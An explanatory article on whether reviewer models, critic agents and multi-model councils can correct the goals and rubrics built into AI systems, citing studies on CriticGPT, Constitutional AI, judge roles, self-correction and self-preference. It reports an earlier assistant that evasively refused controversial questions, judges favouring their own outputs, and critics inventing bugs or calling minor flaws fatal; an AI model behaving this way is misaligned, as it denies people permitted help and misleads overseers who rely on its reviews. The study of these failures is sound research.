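# Can Reviewer Models and Ensembles Correct the Assumptions Built into an AI System?

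## What reviewer models are asked to correct

A reviewer model, or critic, is an AI model used to find faults in another model's output or its own. Most reviewers are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from vast amounts of text how to respond to requests in writing. Developers use them to check computer code, research reports, mathematical proofs and ordinary chatbot answers. The practical reason, as *DeepCritic* (2025) notes, is that human feedback on increasingly capable models would be too expensive and difficult to collect.

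*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) defines a reviewer's skill as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". Such flaws could include a wrong sum or a correct answer to a badly chosen question. Reviewers do catch some wrong sums. People disagree about whether adding reviewers can also correct the goal, written rules and prompts that designers give a system, and the standard by which its reviewers judge.

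### Draft, critique, revision, selection

In the basic cycle, one model writes a draft. A reviewer receives the original request and the draft, then writes a critique, usually a list of faults. The first model revises the draft, or the reviewer makes the changes itself. If there are several drafts, a model or a person selects among them, or the selection is made by vote. The cycle can repeat until the reviewer finds no more faults or the budget runs out.

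*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early reviewer model for code that OpenAI based on GPT-4. It takes a question and an answer and returns comments, each attached to a quoted passage. One request was for a Python function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". The answer only checked whether a file's path began with that name, and CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around the check with a similarly named directory.

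To test CriticGPT, the team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code and record them. CriticGPT found more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who took a median of around fifty minutes per example, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The count depends on a record of known bugs, so it covers only what somebody had already classed as a fault.

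### Why checking might be easier than producing

Much of the case for reviewers rests on the generation-verification gap, which is the finding that models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of a model that does better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?". To produce the name, the model has to choose from a whole vocabulary, one fragment at a time, while to check it, the model only has to choose between yes and no.

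The three researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them during training. The models learned to recognise a fact before they learned to state it. However, after training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer in their own replies but often still accepted the old one as well when checking answers.

In mathematics and computing the gap has another source. Take a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Nobody knows a fast general method for finding one, but a proposed route is easy to check by following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves a related result about language models that also score answers. Such a model scores an answer by the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before.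 The theorem shows that the model can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones while its chance of producing a right one grows by no more than a constant factor. If that factor is three and the chance began at one in a million, the model can check answers to a problem that it has at most a three-in-a-million chance of solving on each attempt.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, human annotators marked every step in solutions by three models, and each model then judged its own steps. The share of steps a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had got right. A model that approved everything would have scored the same on both, so the models must have identified some of their own bad steps.

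All of this evidence relies on a standard that existed beforehand, such as the capital of France, whether a route closes, or the step that annotators marked. Davidson and colleagues treat matters of taste separately, because a model may prefer a stronger model's writing to its own, but no objective measure can settle which is better. None of these experiments concerns the choice of a goal.

### Why developers add a different model

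*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* raises a doubt about self-review, which is that a model aware of a flaw would presumably not have produced it. Developers therefore often give the review to a different model, expecting it to make different mistakes. If each of two reviewers misses a fault one time in five, and their misses are independent, both miss it only one time in twenty-five. This benefit shrinks when errors are correlated, meaning that the models share mistakes more often than independent models would.

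GitHub has built this reasoning into Copilot CLI, its command-line coding assistant. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, a critic from another model family reviews the main agent's plans, code and tests because it is "less likely to share the same blind spots". A GPT model can review Claude's work, and Claude has been able to review GPT's since May 2026 (GitHub, 2026). The critic cannot edit files, and the main agent decides what to do with its comments.

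In GitHub's own tests on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard coding problems from real projects, the critic closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The errors GitHub says it caught include two that nobody would have defended. One was a proposed scheduler that would have started and exited at once without running any jobs. The other was a loop that kept overwriting the same entry, which silently dropped three of four filter categories from every search.

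### Councils of models

Other designs give several models the same question. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, published a small program called LLM Council. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reproduces his description, in which models answer a query, then review and rank one another's work, before a "Chairman LLM" writes the final response.

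VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy* describes how the program handled a query. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 first answered it in parallel. Each model then ranked the others' answers, shown without names, for accuracy and insight. The chairman, a Gemini model, used the query, all the answers and the rankings to write one combined reply.

Karpathy tried the council on book chapters. The models consistently praised GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and ranked Claude last, but he found GPT-5.1 "too wordy" and preferred Gemini. VentureBeat took this as a hint that models have shared biases, though one reader's impressions are weak evidence for that. The episode does show that four models can agree on what counts as insight while their user disagrees.

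Perplexity, an AI search company, turned a similar idea into a product called Model Council. According to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*, it launched on 5 February 2026 and was available only to subscribers to the company's Max plan. The user picks three models, and each answers the same question independently. Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models* explains that a further model, the synthesiser, then builds a table of where the answers agree, where they diverge and what only one of them contains. The technology site CIOL adds that the synthesiser resolves conflicts "where possible" and produces a single answer. The three models never read one another's work, so any criticism comes from the synthesiser or the user.

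Microsoft sells both patterns in Researcher, the research assistant in its Copilot software. Microsoft says that in Critique mode, GPT writes a report and Claude then goes over it. The other mode is also called Model Council. Microsoft says it keeps each model's full report and adds a summary of where they agree and differ.

### What the designers settle beforehand

Each of these systems has a *frame*, which is everything people decide before it starts work: its goal, its written rules, its prompts, the options it considers, and the standard by which people or other models judge its output.

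Part of the frame is set during training, when developers choose the data from which a model learns what good answers look like. They then give the system a goal, such as answering a customer's question or keeping a cost down. They often also write a specification of what the system should do, including its rules and principles. A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request, turns all this into directions for a particular job.

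Reviewers bring further settings with them, the most explicit of which is the rubric, the list of criteria by which a reviewer judges. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) lists the criteria for Microsoft's Critique as the reliability of sources, the completeness of the report and the grounding of every key claim in a citation. The same post reports a gain of 7.0 points on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. GPT-5.2 graded those tasks, also using rubrics, so the gain is measured by criteria the benchmark had set in advance. A rubric can also exclude things. GitHub, for example, configures its critic to ignore style, formatting and naming.

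Designers also assign the reviewers' roles. Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning Verification and Decision Making* (2026) suggests a sceptic, an implementation lead, reviewers for student experience and for equity and accessibility, a citation checker and a final synthesiser. Whoever designed this council chose to include a reviewer for accessibility but not, for example, one for cost. Designers decide how to combine the reviewers' findings, too. Karpathy's chairman can smooth over an objection raised by only one reviewer, while Perplexity's table lists it separately. Experiments would have to show how strongly such choices steer a reviewer.

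### Two kinds of error in a clinic's schedule

Suppose a clinic tells a scheduling model to minimise average waiting time and uses reviewer models to check the schedules against that goal. The clinic has one doctor, who must see patients one at a time. Four patients are waiting when the doors open. Three need ten minutes each. The fourth has several chronic illnesses, takes many medicines, and needs forty minutes.

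If the draft schedule puts two patients in the same slot, it contains an *error within the frame*, a mistake by the standard the designers set. A reviewer can find the error by checking the schedule against the rule. The scheduler then moves one patient, and everybody agrees that the schedule has improved.

The order of the patients is another matter.

| Order of visits | Waits in minutes | Average wait |
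|---|---|---|
| Forty-minute visit first | 0, 40, 50, 60 | 37.5 |
| Forty-minute visit last | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 15 |

For any list of patients who are all waiting from the start, the total wait is lowest when the shortest visits go first. If a forty-minute visit comes just before a ten-minute one, swapping them makes one patient wait forty minutes less and the other ten minutes more, so the total falls by thirty minutes. Repeating such swaps until none is left puts the visits in order from shortest to longest. On a full day's list, patients with complex needs end up at the end of the day, every day. If the clinic also lets short walk-in visits go ahead of them, it may never see them.

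This is the best schedule available under the goal as written. But it is presumably not what the clinic wants, since its sickest patients now see a tired doctor with no time to spare if a visit runs over. This is an *error of the frame*, a fault in the goal, question or standard itself, which means output can pass every check and still be wrong. If a reviewer proposed seeing the complex patient first, its schedule would be two and a half times as bad by the clinic's own measure.

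Changing a system's assumptions changes which errors a reviewer can catch. If the clinic adds a rule that complex patients must be seen before noon, any reviewer can flag a later appointment as a violation. But someone has to see the need for the rule first. Software engineers make a similar distinction between verification, which checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it is the product people need.

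This has happened in real clinics. Some scheduling systems predict which patients will miss their appointments and deliberately book a second patient into those slots. Where the predictions rate Black patients as less likely to turn up, those patients are put in double-booked slots more often and wait longer. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) traced such disparities to the traditional objective of minimising the cost of the schedule. Black patients can wait 30% longer than others, according to *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a release from INFORMS, the society that published the study. The researchers proposed a new objective that took race into account, which removed the disparity at a similar cost.

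### What people claim for added reviewers

On the strictest view, no added reviewer can work outside the system's built-in assumptions, because whoever adds it also gives it a goal, a rubric and perhaps a role, and decides how much its objections count. For example, a hundred reviewers checking the clinic's average wait would all approve the late appointments.

The opposite hope is that a large enough panel of models from different companies, trained on different data under different rules, will include one that recognises the problem with sending frail patients to the end of the queue. GitHub's announcement of its critic suggests a similar hope when it lists "assumptions worth questioning" among the things the critic should raise.

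Several positions lie between these. Duke University holds that a council can help people judge better by checking assumptions and bringing out disagreement, but that it organises expertise and cannot replace it. Another possible view is that reviewers can recognise a bad goal, but only a person with authority can change it. A third is that fresh evidence, such as complaints from the patients who wait until evening, matters more than the number of reviewers.

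Part of the dispute is about how much the word "frame" covers. If it covers everything the models learned in training, the strict view is close to true by definition, because a model has nothing else to draw on until it gets new evidence. But training data includes a great deal of medical writing, with plenty about the needs of frail patients, so a reviewer could use one part of the frame to object to another. Evidence is needed to show whether reviewers do this in practice and whether anyone or anything acts on their objections.

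## How designers' choices decide what a reviewer looks for

### Written principles in Constitutional AI

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was early to use reviewer models in training. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Instead, they wrote roughly ten principles in plain English, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them in two stages.

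The first stage is a loop of critique and revision, starting with an assistant that has been trained only to be helpful and so tends to go along with harmful requests. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers then added a prewritten instruction to identify ways in which the answer was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Given a second prewritten instruction to remove such content, it rewrote the answer to advise against the idea. The researchers repeated the loop several times, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a model on the final versions.

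The model wrote the critique, but the researchers chose the seven adjectives describing what it had to look for, and none of them is about accuracy. Under that instruction, an answer that was polite and lawful but factually wrong would pass.

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request. A model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is better according to one of the principles. The researchers use these choices to train a preference model, which scores answers, and then train the assistant to give answers that score well. The principles therefore supply the wording of each critique request in the first stage and the criterion for each comparison in the second. The researchers kept human judgements for helpfulness.

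Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way" and that a larger group of stakeholders should rework them. They also argue that developers cannot avoid choosing some principles, even if these remain hidden.

Their paper gives a good example of people correcting an error of the frame. Anthropic's previous assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers who rated its answers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant was doing well by a faulty standard. The researchers saw the problem and aimed instead for an assistant that explains why it refuses. They also told the crowdworkers comparing the new models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

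A constitution can also be as short as one principle. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tried roughly the principle that the model should do what is best for humanity. The largest models they trained this way became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power, though the researchers concluded that specific principles were useful too. A model given such a general principle has to supply most of the standard itself, from what it learned earlier about what is good for people.

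Developers still train models on written principles, and the documents have become longer. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for much of its guidance. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers. In 2024 OpenAI introduced a related method, deliberative alignment, in which models learn the text of the company's safety rules and practise reasoning about them. A judge model that is given the rules scores the results.

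### Rubrics and roles

A rubric can set how much each criterion counts as well as list the criteria. The National Institute of Korean Language, for example, has a collection of essays that trained raters scored out of 25 for content, 10 for organisation and 10 for expression. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) used these essays to test AI judges (reviewers that give scores) and converted each criterion to a five-point scale. The conversion is reasonable for comparing scores one criterion at a time, but a plain average of the converted scores gives content a third of the weight, where the original points gave it more than half.

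| Essay | Content (of 25) | Organisation (of 10) | Expression (of 10) | Total (of 45) | Average after conversion (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong argument, badly written | 25 | 4 | 4 | 33 | 3.0 |
| Thin argument, well written | 15 | 8 | 8 | 31 | 3.7 |

The first essay wins on total points and the second wins on the average, although the marks for each criterion are the same under both schemes. Two reviewers could each apply one of these schemes correctly and still disagree about which essay is better.

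Song and colleagues kept the rubric fixed and changed the role they assigned to the judge. They tested six fairly small models on 600 of the Korean essays and 700 summaries of English news articles. In the simplest arrangement, one model scored each text alone, while in the main alternative the same model played both a strict judge and a lenient one. The strict judge had to assume that the essay had flaws and give no more than 3 without specific evidence of quality. The lenient judge had to give at least 3 unless there was an obvious flaw. After scoring separately, the two judges read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own scores, repeating this step for a total of four times. The final score was the average of the two judges' scores.

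The table compares each arrangement with human raters. To calculate the root-mean-square error, the researchers squared each gap between a model's score and the human score, averaged the squares and took the square root, so large gaps count for more.

| Arrangement | Essays: mean score | Essays: error | Summaries: mean score | Summaries: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | – | 4.29 | – |
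| One judge, no role | 3.35 | 0.64 | 3.94 | 0.68 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.97 | 3.67 | 0.88 |
| One lenient judge | 3.57 | 0.58 | 4.23 | 0.50 |
| Two neutral judges in discussion | 3.25 | 0.73 | 3.96 | 0.69 |
| Strict and lenient judges in discussion | 2.90 | 0.94 | 3.83 | 0.81 |
| The same, with scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.04 | 3.67 | 0.99 |

Pairing a strict judge with a lenient one did not balance them, as a designer might hope it would. For the essays, the midpoint between their separate scores was 3.15, but the pair settled on 2.90, so the lenient judge moved further than the strict one. Most of the harm came from the roles, because two neutral judges who exchanged views in the same way stayed close to a single judge's result. Hiding the judges' scores from each other increased the error, although the researchers had suspected that seeing the scores might distort their judgments.

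The strict role had much less effect on the order of the essays. A strict judge ranked them about as well as a judge with no role (its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.499, compared with 0.504), so the role mostly lowered scores across all the essays. In a system with a pass mark, a strict judge would fail many more essays, but its ranking of them would stay much the same.

The lenient judge came closest to the human scores, but a judge with no role ranked the texts slightly better. Song and colleagues suspect that the lenient judge's closeness was partly a coincidence, since the human raters were fairly generous. Its scores might well have been further from those of stricter raters.

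### Tone in debates

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) varied the tone models used with one another. Committees of two or three models discussed 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. At each turn, a model received a friendly instruction, a hostile instruction, or no instruction about tone. The friendly instruction was to seek common ground and concede good points, and the hostile one was to stress-test each position and avoid agreeing without a substantive reason. With each reply, the model also labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering and gave its current answer to the survey question.

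Qian ran this with committees made up of three copies of one GPT-5.6 model, three different GPT-5.6 models, or a mixture of models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Thinking Machines. Depending on the committee, the models labelled 71–96% of their replies as strong agreement under friendly instructions and 10–19% under hostile ones. A separate model that saw neither the labels nor the instructions rated a sample of the replies, and its ratings matched the labels 82–92% of the time. So the tone instruction changed what the models wrote as well as how they labelled it.

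It had little effect on their answers. Models finished with the option they had started with in 92–97% of comparisons. Qian then privately told one model to oppose its partner's central conclusion. Across 300 such cases, 76% of the partner's replies leaned towards disagreement, compared with 26% when the debate ran naturally. But the partner changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% before.

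These questions have no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the models ought to have changed their minds. It also used only one wording for each tone. Still, it gives developers a reason to be careful when they read a record of a debate, since the models may have raised many objections or broadly agreed because they were instructed to object or to get along.

In one debate, a model switched positions after its partner pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the model had missed. Qian suggests this is rare when every model starts from the same prompt and knowledge.

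### What the reviewer sees

Designers also decide what a reviewer sees. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include a statement about how its authors used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 of these papers and changed only that statement. The statements ranged from no AI use, to help with grammar or code, to an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, to a paper written entirely by AI. Six AI reviewers filled in a form based on the conference's own, with ratings from 0 to 10. They read each version twice, although two of them saw only four of the statements to save money. This produced 23,652 reviews.

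Statements about help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. The statement about an AI agent lowered the ratings of three reviewers. When the researchers asked for a rating alone, the average rating from Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell by 0.48 points and the average from Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell by 0.19. The third reviewer, Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text, and its most likely rating fell by 0.11. When the statement said that AI had done everything, every reviewer's average rating fell, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points.

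The drop of 4.12 points came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, again when it gave only a rating. When the same model wrote a review first, the drop was 0.51 points. A designer who picks the rating-only format to save money could therefore make one sentence about the authors' methods lower the rating about eight times as much.

Not everybody would call this a bias, since people have reasons to doubt experiments that an AI agent ran and might want a reviewer to take the statement into account. Leysen and colleagues reply that the reviewers lowered their ratings of otherwise identical papers without checking any code or data. They suggest that conferences could require the statement but hide it from the reviewer. Either way, the organisers have to decide whether the statement is relevant to a paper's quality.

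Software developers face a similar decision about code, which often arrives with its author's assurance that it works. One developer tested the effect of such assurances in *cross-agent-review*, a small experiment with six code changes, five of them with a planted bug, and 96 reviews by two AI reviewers. Claude, one of the two, found the bug every time. It called the bug critical in nine of ten reviews when it saw no assurance, and in six or seven of ten when it saw one. This is weak evidence because the difference is only two or three reviews, the developer graded the reviews by keyword search, and some of the strongest assurances revealed the bug by mentioning its type.

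### Who speaks to whom, and how the results are combined

When several models work on a problem, the designer decides which of them read one another's work and in what order. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which models estimating probabilities failed in different ways, depending on how they were arranged. In the first, the models criticised one another's views until the minority view disappeared, even though it may have been the better one. In the second, they worked in sequence, and the later models settled on a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the third, the models had to reach a consensus, and their estimates stayed near the midpoint. Three cases are too few to show how often such failures happen.

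How a conference turns reviews into decisions also matters. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that uses a single AI reviewer and accepts the top 27.4% of papers, ICLR's 2026 acceptance rate. They gave the AI-agent statement to one accepted paper at a time and checked whether it lost its place. Some papers lose their place just from being read again, so the researchers subtracted that share.

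With Jev's most likely rating, the statement raised the share of accepted papers that lost their place by 13 percentage points. A conference could also use the average of all the possible ratings, weighted by the probabilities Jev gives them. With that average, the increase was 77 percentage points for the same reviews. Suppose Jev first gives a paper a 60% chance of deserving an 8 and a 40% chance of deserving a 6, and the statement changes these to 52% and 48%. The most likely rating stays at 8, but the weighted average falls from 7.20 to 7.04. That is enough to lose a place if many papers are close to the cut-off, as they were here.

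In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues tried to count how often multi-agent systems fail and why. They studied more than 200 records of these systems at work, built with seven software frameworks, and sorted the failures into 14 types in three main groups. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), problems with the specification made up 41.77% of failures, misalignment between agents 36.94%, and problems with checking the result 21.30%. The collection has since grown to 1,642 records, and the first group is now called system design issues. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out, the three groups match three places where people can build in a check: the descriptions of tasks and roles, the handoffs between agents, and the test for when the work is done.

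Designers could be responsible for less or more than 42% of the failures. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists disobeying the task description as one type of failure in the specification group, but in those cases the designers may have written a good rule that the model broke. The share could also be higher, because the third group includes missing quality checks, which somebody must have left out.

The count also includes only cases where somebody saw that the system did not do what it was supposed to do. This limit matters more for errors of the frame. The clinic schedule that put the frailest patients last, for example, would presumably be counted as a success because it met its goal.

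### Whether the model matters as much as the prompt

There is good evidence that the choice of model matters at least as much as the instructions. When the papers in the study by Leysen and colleagues carried a statement that the authors had used no AI, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them an average of 3.95 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave them 8.08 on the same form. That gap is far larger than the effect of the AI-agent statement on any reviewer. The reviewers also disagreed about which papers were better, with rank correlations between models as low as 0.15.

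Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, changed the model while keeping the prompts fixed. The study used 48 papers on AI safety from three large conferences, half of them accepted and half rejected. For each paper, Jin compared the concerns in an AI review with the human reviewers' concerns, and noted which ones the area chair, the person who oversees a paper's review, had treated as decisive. No concern counted as decisive for an accepted paper, so any concern an AI reviewer marked as decisive for one of those papers was a false alarm.

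Two of the review systems ran on both Claude Opus and the older GPT-4o. One uses a single prompt, and the other has the model reflect on its review and improve it. A third system, which works through a paper in structured steps, ran only on Opus.

| System and model | Concerns per paper | Human concerns found (rejected papers) | Decisive concerns found (rejected papers) | Concerns called decisive (accepted papers) |
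|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, Opus | 10.6 | 44% | 68% | 49% |
| Single prompt, GPT-4o | 5.2 | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| Reflection, Opus | 11.5 | 44% | 65% | 36% |
| Reflection, GPT-4o | 4.8 | 22% | 37% | 55% |
| Structured steps, Opus | 8.3 | 17% | 22% | 37% |

Switching from Opus to GPT-4o with the prompts unchanged cut the share of decisive concerns found from 68% to 26% for the single prompt and from 65% to 37% for a second system. The model therefore matters a great deal, but so does the method. The structured system found only 22% on Opus, slightly less than the single prompt found on GPT-4o, the weaker model.

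Jin warns that the paired comparisons do not measure the relative size of the two effects. The systems differ in more than their wording, and language models helped match the concerns and judge how serious each was, so the figures for false alarms are approximate.

The two effects also depend on each other. When Jin replaced Opus with GPT-4o, the false alarm rate fell by about half in the single-prompt system but rose from 36% to 55% in the one that uses reflection. Similarly, Song and colleagues found that their strict and lenient roles more than doubled GPT-4o-mini's error on the essays, from 0.52 to 1.21, but left the error of Gemma3-27B, a Google model, at 0.53. When they gave the two roles to different models, the error was 0.75 with Gemma3-27B as the strict judge and Qwen3.5-9B as the lenient one, and 1.14 with the roles reversed. A developer who has tested a prompt on one model therefore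 cannot assume that it will work the same way on another.

Even so, the designers still decide what a reviewer looks for, since they also choose the model. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues, who argue that better models don't remove the need for good design. They compare multi-agent systems to organisations, which can fail badly if their structure is flawed, even when everyone in them is capable. Their evidence comes from systems built by 2025, and some of the failures they recorded may be rarer with newer models.

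Jin's results suggest that a stronger model may not by itself fix a reviewer system's poor judgment of which problems are serious. Running on Opus, the single-prompt system was good at finding the problems that human reviewers had found, but it called nearly the same share of its concerns decisive on accepted papers (49%) as on rejected ones (52%). In one case, human reviewers had noted that a paper's main measure lacked formal validation, and the area chair considered the point resolved. The system found the same weakness and treated it as fatal.

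## One model checking its own answer

The simplest reviewer is the model that wrote the answer. It rereads the answer, looks for faults and revises it without any outside information. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. By 2023 several papers had reported large gains from it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) investigated where those gains came from in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

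### Review with and without an answer key

Huang and colleagues asked a model a question, asked it to review its answer and report any problems, then asked the question again with the review included. They did this up to twice per question. Some earlier studies had also checked each answer against the correct one and stopped as soon as the model got it right. Huang and colleagues tested the procedure with and without this check. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

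| Model and test | First answer | Reviewed, with answer key | One review, no key | Two reviews, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Much of the improvement comes from the answer key, which sends a model back only when it is wrong, so the model can't spoil a right answer. The everyday questions have five options each. If a model got 75.8% right at first and then guessed at random on the rest, up to twice, among the options it had not yet tried, it would finish with about 88%. GPT-3.5's 89.7% is therefore little evidence of self-criticism.

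Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every row of the table. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often turned a right one into a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Another reported gain came from an incomplete first prompt. On a writing task with set requirements, review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt had. When the researchers put that information into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before review and 75.1 after it. The model had not discovered this small error of the frame; the people who wrote the review prompt had already supplied the missing information.

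### The same mistake in two places

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it fails to use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these cases by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the model's own reply already contains the mistake, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model continues from there. In the other, the mistake is in the user's message. A model that corrects the user's mistake but not its own has the knowledge and fails to use it.

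Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and calculates it as one minus the ratio of the two success rates. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is the user's and 20% of the time when it is the model's own, the blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The test questions ranged from trivial sums to harder mathematics with mistakes that language models had actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

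Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had much of the ability to correct themselves. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data, which mostly contains polished answers and rarely includes someone making a mistake and fixing it. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Reasoning models, which learn to write out long working before they answer, had small or negative blind spots. A negative blind spot means the model was slightly better at correcting its own mistakes than the user's.

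Evidence also suggests that the faulty text itself makes errors harder to correct. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that restarted from a point before the error corrected it two to four times as often as models that continued from the faulty text. However, *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that even models not trained for reasoning could sometimes recover without restarting after researchers had tampered with their working.

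Tsui warns against reading 64.5% as the rate at which models miss their own mistakes in ordinary use, because the experimenter chose the mistakes. In a separate test, Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as somebody else's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) recommends moving an answer into a fresh conversation for review. Tsui's result limits what developers can expect from this, though explicitly asking the model to look for faults might find more.

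### Preference for its own writing

Reviewers often have to choose between drafts, and a model may favour the one it wrote. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, using summaries of 2,000 news articles. They showed a model two summaries, one of which it had written, and asked which was better. Because the order of the options often sways models, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. They also had each model rate single summaries from one to five.

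All three models favoured their own summaries when they compared pairs. If two models compare their summaries with each other's and agree about quality, their average support for their own summaries should add up to 100%, but it added up to more. This is evidence of favouritism even without knowing which summaries were better.

The researchers also asked the models which summaries they had written, and GPT-4 answered correctly 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries made them favour those summaries more, roughly in proportion to how well they recognised them. Panickssery and colleagues suspect that recognition causes the preference, but say the correlation alone cannot prove it.

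More recent work suggests that some of the apparent favouritism arises because a model that cannot solve a problem also has trouble judging the answers, and may choose its own wrong answer more or less at random. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. When a judge's own answer was the worse of two, they replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model and checked whether the judge still voted for it.

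About half of the results from four earlier studies lost statistical significance when the studies were repeated with this control. On a set of open-ended requests, for example, Google's Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 43.5%, which was 22.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 33.5%, which was 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Some models therefore show self-preference and others don't, so a developer would have to test for it with a similar control. The judges in the study were mostly models from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

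### Training a model to correct itself

The early failures came from asking models to correct themselves when nobody had trained them to. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, SCoRe, for training this skill directly. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and is rewarded for good results. Here the model answered a mathematics problem, read an instruction saying there might be an error, and answered again.

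Rewarding correct answers is not enough to teach a model to correct itself, because it can earn the reward by doing its best the first time and then leaving its answer alone. The researchers therefore first trained the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. They then trained both answers together, adding a bonus proportional to the second answer's score minus the first's. This gave the model extra reward for correcting a wrong answer and a heavy penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

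The researchers used the correct answers in training but did not give them to the model during the tests. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash as percentages of all 500 problems. The middle row shows results after training on examples of wrong answers paired with right ones, without reinforcement learning.

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
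|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for self-correction | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Examples of corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before training, reviewing its own answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points, whereas after training it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Only 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers, although the trained model also had fewer wrong answers to correct. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from 9.5% before training.

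In one example, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It correctly calculated the product as 192 but gave the remainder as 1, then corrected this to 3 on its second attempt.

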